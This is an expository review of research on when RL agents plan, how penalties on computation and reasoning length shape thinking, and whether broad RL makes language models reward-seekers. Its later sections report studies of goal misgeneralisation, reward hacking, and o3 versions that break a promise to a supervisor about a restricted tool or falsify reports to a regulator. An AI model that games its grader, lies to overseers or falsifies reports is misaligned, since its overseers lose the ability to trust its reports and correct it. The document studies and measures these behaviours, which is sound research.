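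To show that an agent plans with its model, experimenters need evidence about how it reaches its choices. In the Sokoban network, experimenters found the plan before the network acted on it, watched the plan change, and altered it to produce different behaviour.

### Which features of the training made planning pay?

Sokoban has several features that should favour planning. The levels vary too much for the network to memorise them, mistakes can be permanent, and the network can compute for some time before it has to commit to a move. These features fit the predictions from research on human planning and learned optimisers, but the experiments tested some of them much more directly than others.

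| Feature | What experimenters varied | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Number of levels | 1,000, 10,000 or 900,000 in training | Networks trained on 1,000 levels performed worse even on those levels |
| Permanent mistakes | Nothing during training | Thinking time helps the player avoid early pushes that block a level |
| Computation before a move | Number of layers and repeats | Larger networks usually did better, and repeats alone were not enough |
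| Layout of the memory | A grid or a single list | Only the networks with a grid gained from extra thinking time |
| Amount of training | Tests at many points during training | Plans and the benefit of thinking time appeared early |

Varying the number of training levels comes closest to a direct test of whether variety produces planning. In Guez and colleagues' experiment, networks trained on only 1,000 levels didn't master even those, although the simplest prediction is that they would memorise them and then fail on new ones. Guez and colleagues suggest that a large set includes enough easy levels to prepare the network for hard ones. More variety may therefore have made learning easier as well as making memorised answers less useful.

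Network size complicates the prediction further. With 10,000 training levels, a small network's success rate was 33.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the ones it had trained on. For a larger network, with three layers and three repeats, the gap was only 6.5 points. The larger network relied less on having seen a level before, even though one might expect it to memorise more. It also did about three times as much computation, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more weights from the effect of more time to plan. And Guez and colleagues measured how many levels each network solved, which doesn't show how much planning went into the solutions.

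Wang and colleagues did vary the structure of the training tasks, though in much simpler games. Some networks trained on pairs of levers whose chances of paying always added up to 1, so a loss on one lever was evidence that the other was more likely to pay. These networks did well on new pairs of the same kind. When the two chances were independent, they did worse than networks trained on unrelated levers. The strategy a network learns depends on the regularities in its training, but this experiment compared ways of learning about rewards and did not involve planning routes.

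The evidence on permanent mistakes comes from giving the trained network extra time. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked at levels that their network solved with six thinking steps but failed without them. Without the extra thinking, the network pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early. The extra time helped it avoid a move that earned a point at once but could make the rest of the level impossible. This explains why planning is useful in Sokoban once a network can do it, but it doesn't show that a network would fail to develop planning in a game where mistakes can be undone.

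Experimenters could test whether the pressure to plan comes more from permanent mistakes or from varied levels. They could train identical networks on the same levels, letting some only push boxes and others pull them too. They could repeat this with few and many levels, then use probes and edits to compare the networks' plans. If permanent mistakes create the pressure, the networks that can pull boxes should plan less, since they can undo more of their moves. If variety matters more, the number of levels should make the bigger difference.

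## What happens when training puts a price on complexity or thinking?

Training penalized the Sokoban network slightly for every step, but not for the computation it did within a step. People behave as if planning carries a penalty, so agents that are also penalized for thinking make a closer comparison. Engineers can penalize an agent for the complexity of its policy, the time it spends planning or the length of its written reasoning.

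### A simple default with exceptions

Someone learning a bus timetable could memorise every departure, or remember "on the hour, except for the 3:10". The second is shorter, even though it includes a correction. The minimum description length principle, from information theory, generalises this idea. It favours the account of the data with the shortest total description, counting both the rule and the corrections to it.

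Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, applied this to behaviour. Their agent has a default policy, π₀, and a control policy, π, and training maximises:

E[R] − λ × [L(π₀) + L(π | π₀)]

E[R] is the expected reward. L(π₀) is the number of bits needed to describe the default policy, and L(π | π₀) is the number of additional bits needed to describe how the control policy differs from it. The parameter λ (lambda) sets how heavily each bit is penalized.

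The two policies are neural networks with the same size, design and inputs. At each step, the default network gives a probability for every action. The control network then replaces these probabilities with its own, and the agent acts on those. A model-free algorithm trains the control network to earn reward, with a penalty for departing from the default. The default network learns to copy the control network, but with random noise in its weights. A weight that works only at an exact value holds more information than one that still works with noise added, so a penalty on that information pushes the default towards simple behaviour.

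Suppose the agent reaches a junction where a cue shows whether its goal is on the left or the right, and the control policy always turns the correct way. If the default gives that turn probability p, the penalty for departing from the default is log₂(1/p) bits. For a default that turns left 90% of the time, the penalty is 0.15 bits when the goal is on the left and 3.32 bits when it is on the right. The table compares three defaults, with illustrative figures for the number of bits needed to describe each one.

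| Default policy | Bits to describe it | Total bits if the goal is on the left 90% of the time | Total bits if the goal is on the left 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Turn left 90% of the time | 0.2 | 0.67 | 1.94 |
| Follow the cue | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

When one goal is much more common, the default with the lowest penalty ignores the cue, and the control policy handles the exceptions. The default should follow the cue when both goals are equally common.

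The penalty can also change what the agent does. Suppose the default turns left 90% of the time, the goal is on the right, and reaching it earns 1 point. Turning right uses 3.17 more bits than turning left, so it is worthwhile only if λ, the penalty per bit, is below about 0.32. If the goal earns 5 points, the limit rises to about 1.58. The agent departs from its default when enough reward is at stake, much as the human cost-benefit rule predicts for planning.

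### What the default network learned

Moskovitz and colleagues trained their agent to walk through a grid of four rooms. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022), an earlier draft of the paper, describes a version in which the goal was the top-left corner in 90% of episodes and the bottom-right corner in the other 10%. A cue showed the agent which corner to reach. After 30,000 episodes, the complete agent could reach either goal. When the experimenters removed the control network, the agent always walked to the more frequent goal. The default network also received the cue but had learned to ignore it.

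The complete agent therefore responds to its current goal, while the default network by itself behaves like a habit. This doesn't show that the control network plans, because with only two goals in a small grid, it could have stored a direction for every combination of square and goal.

The more the agent practised, the harder it also became to retrain. It could press a lever that earned 1 point half the time, or do something else for a guaranteed 0.1. After 100 to 2,000 trials, the experimenters made the rewards independent of pressing and trained the agent for another 750 trials. Agents that had practised longer were slower to stop pressing. During practice, the default network had gradually copied the pressing, so the control network was then penalized for doing anything else. Removing the default network weakened the effect.

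This fits the prediction that long training on a fixed task favours stored responses. However, the agent could learn from the new rewards during the test, so the result shows that a habit slowed learning. A devaluation test differs because it allows no new learning about the action.

The penalty also gives the agent something like an aversion to mental effort. In a version of the colour-naming test, the agent chose between an option that usually produced a word in a conflicting ink colour and one that rarely did. Like people, it preferred the option with fewer conflicts, because naming the ink colour of a conflicting word means departing from the default of reading the word.

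### A split that depends on the settings

In the two-step task, Moskovitz and colleagues expected the control network to look model-based and the default network to look model-free. They used a version in which the transitions sometimes reversed and an input showed which transitions were in force. Using this input requires a more complex policy than ignoring it, so the penalty on complexity should keep the default network from using it.

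They found the expected split, but only under settings they call "carefully-chosen". The earlier draft lists 54 combinations of the penalty for departing from the default, the penalty for complexity and the size of the reward. Across much of this range, the networks showed a mix of the two patterns. Either network could look mainly model-based, mainly model-free or mainly repetitive.

The two kinds of control separated cleanly when the complexity penalty had a weight of 100, but the total description length in this task was lowest with a weight of 1. Minimizing description length therefore wouldn't select the setting that separates them. Moskovitz and colleagues note that the penalty needs some scaling because noise in the network's weights is only an approximate measure of complexity, but the experimenter still has to choose the scale.

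This weakens the prediction that a training penalty will make an agent plan only where planning helps. Penalizing complexity can produce a simple default policy for common situations and leave the exceptions to a more capable policy, but the penalty alone doesn't determine whether that second policy plans. The experimenters also built in two networks from the start, so these experiments don't show whether an ordinary network would develop such a division by itself.

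### When is it worth thinking at all?

Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, treat thinking as an action an agent can choose. In their model, a thought changes the agent's internal state but not the outside world, and it earns no reward. It still takes a step, which discounts later rewards by a factor of γ.

The best possible policy in this model never thinks. If an agent thinks and then takes a good action, it could do better by taking that action immediately. Thinking can therefore emerge only while the agent's policy still has room for improvement. Training replaces an action with a thought when, for every action a:

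γ × v(s, τ′) > r(s, a) + γ × E[v(s′, τ)]

Here s is the situation, τ (tau) is the agent's present thought state, and τ′ is the state the thought leads to. The reward for the action is r, s′ is the situation that follows, and v is the value under the agent's current policy. If the best immediate action is worth 0.5 and γ is 0.9, the new thought state must be worth more than about 0.56.

The condition can hold only if the agent already behaves better in one thought state than in another. Hanna and Corrado illustrate this with a corridor in which an agent initially walks away from the goal in one thought state and towards it in the other. After one round of improvement, the agent switches to the useful thought state before it walks. After four rounds, it no longer switches when it is close to the goal. Thinking helps the agent find a good policy, but after ten rounds it no longer needs to think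 and walks straight to the goal from anywhere.

The experimenters also tested whether earlier training can supply these useful thought states. A transformer learned to imitate an agent that walked to the bottom-right corner of a small grid after the symbol A and to the top-left corner after B. They then rewarded it for visiting both corners in order. It learned fastest when it could produce the symbols itself, and ended up writing A, walking to the first corner, writing B and walking to the second. It learned more slowly when it couldn't produce the symbols, and a transformer that hadn't had the earlier training didn't learn the task at all.

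The symbols in this experiment work as reminders of where to go. The formal condition does not require that a thought predict a consequence, so an agent can think in this sense without planning.

Language models seem to meet the condition as well. Hanna and Corrado asked 11 open models to add five four-digit numbers. Without any working, the models were right between 0% and 7.2% of the time. When the experimenters wrote the correct partial sums into the prompt, the figures rose to between 28.5% and 96.1%. The test shows that accurate working makes a right answer more likely, but it does not measure how often the models would produce such working unaided.

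### Learning when to plan

In *When to Plan*, Labiosa and Hanna (2026) studied agents that already had a good planner and only had to learn when to use it. The agents also had a faster reactive policy, which had learned half the tasks by imitating the planner and could be unreliable on the others. Labiosa and Hanna used model-free reinforcement learning to train a separate policy that chose between reacting for one step and making a short, medium or long plan.

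Every action took one unit of time, and planning each step took another half unit, so a ten-step plan took 15 units to make and carry out. Reacting would be faster if it reached the same place in fewer than 15 steps. To help the agent judge which was faster, the experimenters gave it a measure of the reactive policy's uncertainty, its distance from the goal and a short history of its choices.

The table shows the average time cost per episode, where lower is better.

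| Task | Learned choice | Always react | Best fixed plan length | Share of choices that were reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing boxes | 24.3 | 133.0 | 44.7 | 44% |
| Finding a key and opening a door | 25.1 | 135.2 | 27.2 | 24% |
| Moving a robot arm | 12.2 | 132.4 | 30.0 | 77% |
| Maze | 19.3 | 56.2 | 24.5 | 51% |
| Open navigation | 39.6 | 140.8 | 41.2 | 20% |

The learned choice beat every fixed strategy, by a little when one plan length suited the task and by a lot in box pushing, where a careless push can't be undone.

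The agents planned less as the penalty for planning increased and as the share of familiar tasks grew. When every task was familiar, they stopped planning. A little randomness in the effects of actions raised the share of reactive choices from about 45% to 70%, mainly because the agents made fewer long plans. Kim and colleagues saw a similar shift in people.

The agents saved time by planning less often while keeping roughly the same mix of short, medium and long plans, whereas hurried people tend to plan fewer steps ahead.

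In three of the tasks, Labiosa and Hanna also let the reactive policy keep learning from the planner's actions. The policy improved until the agents relied on it completely. This resembles Miller and colleagues' account of how human habits form.

These results are the clearest evidence for the prediction that agents will plan only when the benefit outweighs the penalty, because the experimenters varied the two separately. But the experimenters also supplied the planner and a perfect model of each environment. The agents learned when to use planning, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the same penalty would help a network develop its own planner or prevent it from doing so.

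### What a limit on computation rules out

A strict limit on computation can make some solutions impossible. Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning* that, under some technical conditions, for a given computing budget there are tasks on which policies with a sufficiently larger budget do far better. The proof also limits the length of each policy's program, so a policy can't store an answer for every possible situation.

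A second theorem concerns tasks where a policy with too little computation can match the best policy throughout training but fail on infinitely many longer versions of the same task. A heavy penalty on computation could therefore produce an agent that looks capable in training because it has learned shortcuts that work only on short tasks.

Ghugare and colleagues tested the effect of computation separately from network size by building a network that applies the same block of weights several times before each action. Going from one repeat to ten improved performance up to tenfold on some difficult tasks, but made little difference to navigation. In a puzzle where pressing one switch also flips its neighbours, the network with ten repeats solved 72.3% of training tasks. A network with about five times as many weights and twice as much computation solved 0.3%, so the way the first network repeated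 its computation also mattered.

In a box-moving task, a network with five repeats learned well from the experience of a network that used only one and performed poorly. The experience contained enough information, but the weaker network couldn't use it well, so better exploration was not the main reason for the improvement. Like the Sokoban results with extra thinking steps, this suggests that the time available for computation affects what a network can do with what it has learned.

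Ghugare and colleagues argue against Hanna and Corrado's emphasis on earlier training because their own networks benefited from computation without it, but the two results are compatible. Hanna and Corrado study when an agent will choose to spend a step on thinking. Ghugare and colleagues give the network a fixed amount of computation before every action, with no reward penalty, so it never has to learn that thinking is useful.

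### Charging language models by the token

Engineers often penalise reasoning models for the length of their reasoning. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives a simple version of the reward, which is 0 for a wrong answer and 1 − c × (number of tokens) for a right one. Suppose c is 0.00005, so that every 1,000 tokens reduce the reward for a right answer by 0.05. The table shows the expected reward for a model that can stop after 1,000 tokens or continue to 4,000, using made-up chances of success. In the last row, a right answer is worth 5 instead of 1.

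| Problem | Chance of success, short | Chance of success, long | Expected reward, short | Expected reward, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 95% | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Difficult but solvable | 30% | 60% | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| Too hard for the model | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Easy, at five times the stakes | 90% | 95% | 4.46 | 4.56 |

A model that maximized this reward would reason at length only on problems where that helps or the stakes are high. It would gain nothing by stopping early on a problem it can't solve, because wrong answers score 0 at any length.

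Results from real training have been less consistent. In *To Think or Not to Think*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained small open models on mathematics, penalizing length in both right and wrong answers. In a model with 1.7 billion weights, the penalty shortened reasoning at every level of difficulty. In a larger model, reasoning became shorter and then grew again, mainly because wrong answers became longer. When they rewarded length instead, the models wrote more, but the extra text became increasingly repetitive later in training. Token count is therefore a poor measure of how much useful thinking a model does, and an even poorer measure of whether it plans.

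A uniform penalty can also discourage reasoning on problems that need it. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), applying the same penalty to every reasoning step badly hurt a small model's performance on difficult competition problems. A method that distributed the penalty unevenly across steps was as accurate as one that distributed it evenly, but used 3,486 tokens on average instead of 4,676.

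Many engineers therefore vary the penalty on thinking with the difficulty of the problem. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) describes a penalty that applies to correct answers and is smaller when the model seldom solves the problem. If the penalty is proportional to the success rate, a problem the model solves 10% of the time carries one-ninth of the penalty of one it solves 90% of the time. A model that reasons longer on hard problems after this training has followed an incentive engineers designed for that purpose, and hasn't necessarily learned to weigh the benefit of more thinking against a fixed penalty.

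He and colleagues instead sampled 16 answers to each question and compared the accuracy of the shorter half with that of the longer half. They then rewarded length if the longer answers did better and penalised it if the shorter ones did. The table compares this method, called CARE, with two difficulty-based methods from 2025, ALP and DAST, in a model with 4 billion weights. AIME is a difficult mathematics competition, and MATH500 is a set of mostly easier problems. The accuracy figures are averages over these and two other tests.

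| Training | Tokens on AIME 2025 | Tokens on MATH500 | Ratio | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 12,968 | 4,834 | 2.7 | 52.7% |
| Reward for right answers only | 9,335 | 2,962 | 3.2 | 54.8% |
| ALP | 9,013 | 2,547 | 3.5 | 54.9% |
| DAST | 13,973 | 4,670 | 3.0 | 44.1% |
| CARE | 8,455 | 2,618 | 3.2 | 57.4% |

The original model already wrote 2.7 times as much on the harder test. Rewarding only correct answers shortened its reasoning and raised this ratio to 3.2, the same as with CARE. Training also limited every answer to 6,144 tokens, which may have acted as an implicit length penalty, since a model that reached the limit could not finish its answer. The explicit length penalty therefore explains only part of the reduction in reasoning, and little of the tendency to write more on hard problems.

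### Do models think longest where it helps?

He and colleagues also compared reasoning length with accuracy, using 64 samples per question from models without this extra training. On questions that a model nearly always or almost never solved, accuracy varied little with length. On those it solved between a quarter and three-quarters of the time, accuracy was highest when the reasoning was about as long as in a typical correct answer, and lower when it was much shorter or longer. This correlation doesn't show that length affects accuracy, since a model may write at length when it has already gone wrong. Still, it suggests that a model should reserve its effort for problems of middling difficulty, since it may fail the hardest ones however long it reasons.

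Models don't seem to follow this rule closely. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) found that models reflect more on complex problems, but that wrong answers contain excessive reflection. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) found that people disengage where reasoning models keep going. Rewards that ignore the length of wrong answers could contribute to this difference, because they don't penalize a model for persisting on a problem it fails to solve.

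In other respects, models and people distribute their effort similarly. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) cites a comparison across seven reasoning tasks, in which correlations between the length of models' reasoning and people's response times ranged from 0.34 to 0.89. Longer questions can inflate these correlations because people take longer to read them. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) adjusted for question length and still found a clear relationship in GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI.

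These comparisons concern difficulty, but the best evidence that people weigh mental effort against reward comes from trials in which Kool and colleagues raised the stakes. Training usually gives every correct answer the same reward, so a model has little chance to learn to think harder when more is at stake. Experimenters could mark some training problems and reward correct answers to them five times as much, keep the penalty per token fixed, and check whether the model reasons longer on new problems with the same mark. If it reasons longer even where that doesn't help, it has learned to associate the mark with long answers rather than to judge when thinking is worthwhile.

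Many developers also let users set a model's reasoning effort. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) compared three effort settings in two GPT-OSS models across six tasks. The models' reasoning lengths matched people's response times almost equally well at every setting. Hu and Wang conclude that the models learn this match during training rather than working it out for each problem. If they are right, a model could reason longer about familiar kinds of hard problems without estimating the benefit of further thinking, and it might misjudge a problem that only looks easy.

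## Does broad reinforcement learning produce explicit goals?

Reward can shape a model's behavior even if the model never represents the reward. For example, a penalty on long reasoning can shorten a model's answers without the model representing the penalty. After training on many kinds of task, a model might pursue the outcomes its developers wanted, pursue reward itself, or have a large stock of good responses and no goal. Its training scores could look the same in all three cases.

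### Earning reward without representing it

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward strengthens the computation behind a successful action, whether or not the network represents the reward. Suppose a robot earns a point for every cup it puts away. It could learn to want the cups on the shelf, to want points, or to put away any cup it sees without wanting anything. A robot that learned any of these could earn every point.

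In addition, training can strengthen only what the robot already does. If it never tampers with the counter that records its points, it never earns points by tampering, so no update pushes it towards doing so.

Reward therefore need not become a goal, but the argument does not show how often it does. Unlike the robot, a language model has already learned about software tests and reinforcement learning from text before this training begins. In some early attempts, it may reason about its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. If those attempts score better than the others, training makes such reasoning more common. Researchers call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

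### A coin that never moved

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) gives a standard example of an undetermined goal. The researchers trained an agent on a platform game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still handled the obstacles well but usually ran past the coin to the end. This is called goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for something other than the intended goal.

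The agent had trained on many different layouts, but none of them separated "reach the coin" from "go right". When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places in even a small share of the training levels, agents ran past it much less often. Variety in the coin's position mattered because only that feature distinguished the two goals.

The table extends the example to a hypothetical agent that also receives instructions. It shows how much reward four policies would earn.

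| Training levels | Go right | Fetch the coin | Follow the instructions | Do what the grader rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin always at the right-hand end | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| Coin anywhere | Little | Full | Full | Full |
| Instructions name a coin or a gem, placed anywhere | Little | Some | Full | Full |
| Same instructions, but the grader sometimes pays for the wrong object | Little | Some | Most | Full |

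Adding variety to training removes the narrower policies one by one. But it can't separate following instructions from reward-seeking as long as the grader rewards exactly what the instructions ask for. If the grader makes predictable mistakes, training favours reward-seeking.

None of these policies needs an explicit goal. An agent that finds the coin wherever it lies could be relying on a stored tendency to move towards coins on the screen. Changing the coin's position shows what guides the agent's movement, but not whether the agent predicts that moving will get it the coin.

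Rewarding a model on some tasks can also change its behaviour on others, sometimes for the better. In June 2026, OpenAI described a model trained mostly on ordinary reinforcement-learning data, with a small fraction that rewarded beneficial traits. It behaved better than models trained from the same starting point with the same amount of computation, including outside the data that rewarded those traits. This doesn't show which goal the model learned, because a reward-seeker would show the same traits whenever it expected to be graded on them.

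The order of training may also matter. Developers often alternate between several objectives, and a model that can tell the objectives apart may learn a separate policy for each instead of a single policy for all of them.

### Traits that rise alongside reward

A trait can become more common without earning any reward, as long as it tends to appear in outputs that do. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how the average value of a trait changes between generations:

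change in trait = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω × Δs]

The variable s measures how strongly an output shows the trait, and ω (omega) is the factor by which a training update multiplies that output's probability. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when outputs with more of the trait gain probability. The last term covers changes in s for an individual output. It is zero for any trait that people can judge from the output alone, because a flattering answer remains flattering whichever version of the model wrote it.

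Suppose half of a model's answers agree with a hint from the user, and 80% of those answers are correct, compared with 20% of the others. An update multiplies the probability of every correct answer by 1.2 and of every wrong answer by 0.8. The average factor for agreeing answers is 0.8 × 1.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 1.12, so their share rises from 50% to 56%, even though the reward depends only on correctness. This rise of 0.06 equals the covariance between agreement with the hint and the factor.

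Soubki and colleagues tested this on a small language model with half a billion weights. They gave it multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a hint suggesting an answer, and rewarded it only for answering correctly. The hints were right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the training run. After 100 updates, models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in the test. The Price equation closely tracked this change.

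With four options, a hint that is right half the time is twice as accurate as a random guess, so following it was a useful shortcut for a model that found the sums hard. Like the agent that ran to the right, the model learned a behavior that correlated with success in training. Training could reinforce reward-seeking reasoning in the same way, but only if the model sometimes produces it. In a simpler simulation by the same researchers, no reward could make a trait more or less common if none of the available outputs displayed it.

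The equation describes exactly how a trait spreads, but it doesn't predict which traits will correlate with reward in a given set of tasks. Predicting this requires a theory of how reward-seeking competes with other ways of doing well.

### A race between two ways of scoring

*Physics of RL*, an essay from 2026, offers a toy model of this competition. The essay divides a language model's attempts at a task into those in which it reasons about getting reward and acts on that reasoning, and those in which it doesn't. If p is the share of reward-seeking attempts, the average reward in one environment (a training task with its own rules and scoring) is:

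average reward = p × r + (1 − p) × l

The reward-seeking skill, r, is the average score of the reward-seeking attempts. The local skill, l, is the average score of the rest, which rely on rules of thumb that may not help in other environments. The skill gap is r − l. If 1% of attempts are reward-seeking, with r = 0.8 and l = 0.4, the average reward is 0.404.

Training makes reward-seeking more common while the gap is positive. If each update follows the slope of the average reward, the log-odds of reward-seeking, log(p / (1 − p)), change in proportion to:

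p × (1 − p) × (r − l)

With the numbers above, this is only 0.004, because reward-seeking is too rare to influence many updates. If half of all attempts were reward-seeking, it would be 0.1.

Both skills improve in the meantime, and each improves faster the more attempts use it. Since 99% of attempts use the local skill, it may catch up while reward-seeking is still rare. If it does, reward-seeking stops spreading. The essay defines a skill's learnability as how fast it improves with a given amount of practice.

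In a single environment, reward-seeking can win out over a local skill in two ways. It may start with an advantage that the local skill is slow to overcome, or the two may start level and reward-seeking may improve faster. If neither happens, the model learns good local responses and rarely reasons about reward, which is consistent with Turner's argument.

### Why more environments can tip the balance

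Transfer is the amount that learning in one environment carries over to another. A trick for one puzzle may be useless elsewhere, whereas the habit of asking how the grader will score an answer could help in any environment with a grader. The toy model adds up these contributions. If each of N environments passes on a share c of its learning to every other, learning in each one speeds up by a factor of:

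1 + c × (N − 1)

Suppose the tendency to seek reward transfers with a c of 0.5, local skills don't transfer, and the skill gap, summed over the time the local skill takes to catch up, is 4. The table applies the log-odds equation through the end of training. The numbers are made up, and for simplicity we assume the local skill catches up equally fast however many attempts are reward-seeking.

| Environments | Speed-up | Final share of reward-seeking, starting at 1% | Final share, starting at 0.1% |
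|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 10 | 5.5 | 1.3% | 0.10% |
| 100 | 50.5 | 99% | 0.13% |
| 1,000 | 500.5 | over 99% | over 99% |

The change is sudden because reward-seeking reinforces itself. Once it is common enough to influence many updates, it spreads before the local skill can catch up. If its initial share is a tenth as large, the change requires about ten times as many environments.

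*Physics of RL* defines critical diversity as the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking wins. Each tenfold drop in the initial share of reward-seeking multiplies the critical diversity by roughly the same factor. The pattern also held in simulations of up to 10,000 environments that varied in difficulty, learnability and similarity. In those simulations, reward-seeking had an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as direct skills. The absolute numbers mean little, because the simulations rescaled the distances between environments to make the results comparable.

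These results depend on several simplifications. Each attempt either is or isn't reward-seeking, and both routes can eventually reach a perfect score. The results also assume that getting better at a task without thinking about reward doesn't improve the reward-seeking attempts, even though a model that reasons about its grader still has to write working code. According to the essay, correcting this assumption would make it easier for reward-seeking to win. The essay also leaves out penalties on the length of reasoning, which would count against reward-seeking if thinking about the grader takes extra tokens.

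The toy model's hardest assumption to accept is that ordinary skills don't transfer between environments. A reader of *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic probably generalises well across environments and has nothing to do with reward-seeking. Checking one's work, following instructions and planning a route to the requested outcome are also useful almost everywhere. If these skills transfer as well as reward-seeking does, adding environments speeds up the learning of both, and which one comes to dominate depends on which has the larger advantage. The toy model therefore supports the general prediction that variety favours strategies that work across tasks, but researchers would have to measure the relevant quantities in real models to tell whether reward-seeking is the strategy that dominates.

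In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues later introduced a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same total computation, favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. They tested the decomposition on several reinforcement-learning set-ups and models, which is an advance on a toy model. The prediction is not fully independent of the earlier one, because van der Weij had commented on drafts of the essay.

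The starting point matters in all these theories. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* uses another toy model to illustrate "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which reinforcement learning amplifies tendencies that the model already has. Two models could therefore end up with different goals after the same varied training because they were pretrained on different text.

### Teaching a model what its grader rewards

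A reward-seeker and a model that serves its users behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the users want. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to make the model believe that the grader rewards something other than what the users want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to do this and applies it to versions of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025.

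Telling the model in its prompt that the grader has different preferences doesn't work well. Some models identified the conflict as a test, and at least one sided with the users because it predicted that the test's own grader would reward that. Højmark and colleagues instead trained models further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts, all written as if a certain claim were true. The documents described only what each party preferred, never how an AI behaved, so that the model had no behaviour to copy.

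Their early attempts used one party at a time and failed because of what they call belief transfer. They trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which European law required a certain coding style. The model inferred that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that learns what its grader likes might infer that users like it too, and change its behaviour to please them.

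The final method therefore sets two parties against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers style f and the users prefer the opposite style. A second copy learns the reverse. As Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account, define it, the measure is:

grader gap = rate of f when the grader prefers f − rate of f when the users prefer f

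If the first copy uses f in 70% of its programs and the second in 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that favoured the users would have a negative gap, and one that used f only because the documents kept mentioning it would have a gap near zero.

The experimenters used three coding style choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. The grader's preferences conflicted with those of the users, those of a fictional version of OpenAI's leadership, or the requirements of an invented European law, which served as a control. Each side of a conflict had about 4,600 documents, or 10 million tokens, so that frequency alone would not favor either side.

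To check that the method could find a known motive, the researchers trained three versions of GPT-OSS-120B: one to please the users, one to please the grader and one to please the leadership. On a set of short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trying to please.

They then measured several versions of o3 that OpenAI had saved during a long reinforcement-learning run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow as training went on. The growth was uneven, and it was stronger on some evaluations than on others. Gaps between other parties stayed small and changed comparatively little.

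### A promise to a supervisor

Because quotation marks matter little, Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. In one evaluation, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a restricted tool, then discovers it can't complete its coding task without the tool. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards task completion and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise in about 300 runs per condition.

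| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The odds of breaking the promise were about twice as high under one belief as under the other in the early version, and about 68 times as high in the late version. The model's written reasoning often made the choice explicit. The gap also grew from small to large during training in a second evaluation, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator.

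Before it read any of the documents, the late version broke its promise at a rate close to 87%. Learning that the grader rewarded completion therefore changed little, while learning that it rewarded honesty almost stopped the model from lying. In the early version, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its original level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made both copies more honest, but this can't explain why the copies behaved differently, since both read about it.

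Højmark and colleagues also measured models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to reward-hack, which means getting a high score by cheating on the task. The average gap for GPT-OSS-120B rose from 33 percentage points before this training to 86 after it. The gap changed much less for a version of another model, Kimi K2.5, which matches Redwood's view that this model had internalised the hacking more weakly. A model can reward-hack without seeking reward, since it may learn to skip difficult tests as a fixed response without considering the grader. The large rise in GPT-OSS-120B suggests that its training changed something more general than a fixed response.

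### Other explanations for the gap

Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the situations they tested. These were mostly coding tasks, where reinforcement learning is intense and tests make the grading obvious. The same model might ignore graders in ordinary conversation. The researchers matched the documents for length, variety and tone, but they can't rule out that some unnoticed feature made the grader's preferences more persuasive.

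Another difficulty is that the models did not always use the documents they had read, and recall was low in some environments. If a later version of o3 recalled the documents more readily while coding, its gap would grow even if its attitude to the grader had not changed. The small gaps between other parties don't rule this out, because a model that is indifferent between users and the law will show no gap however well it remembers the documents. To separate the two explanations, experimenters would need to compare versions that recall the documents equally often.

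The models may also have had little reason to favor the alternatives to the grader. In a discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a reader observed that the o3 versions had no safety training, which would normally teach a model to give weight to OpenAI's wishes, and that a company's leadership would be unlikely to care about for-loops. But the same reader noted that GPT-OSS-120B, which had been through safety training, already leaned towards the grader before anyone trained it to cheat.

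*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. It differs from o3 in its starting model, training tasks and much else, so the comparison can't identify what caused the different results, but it shows that reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model side with its grader.

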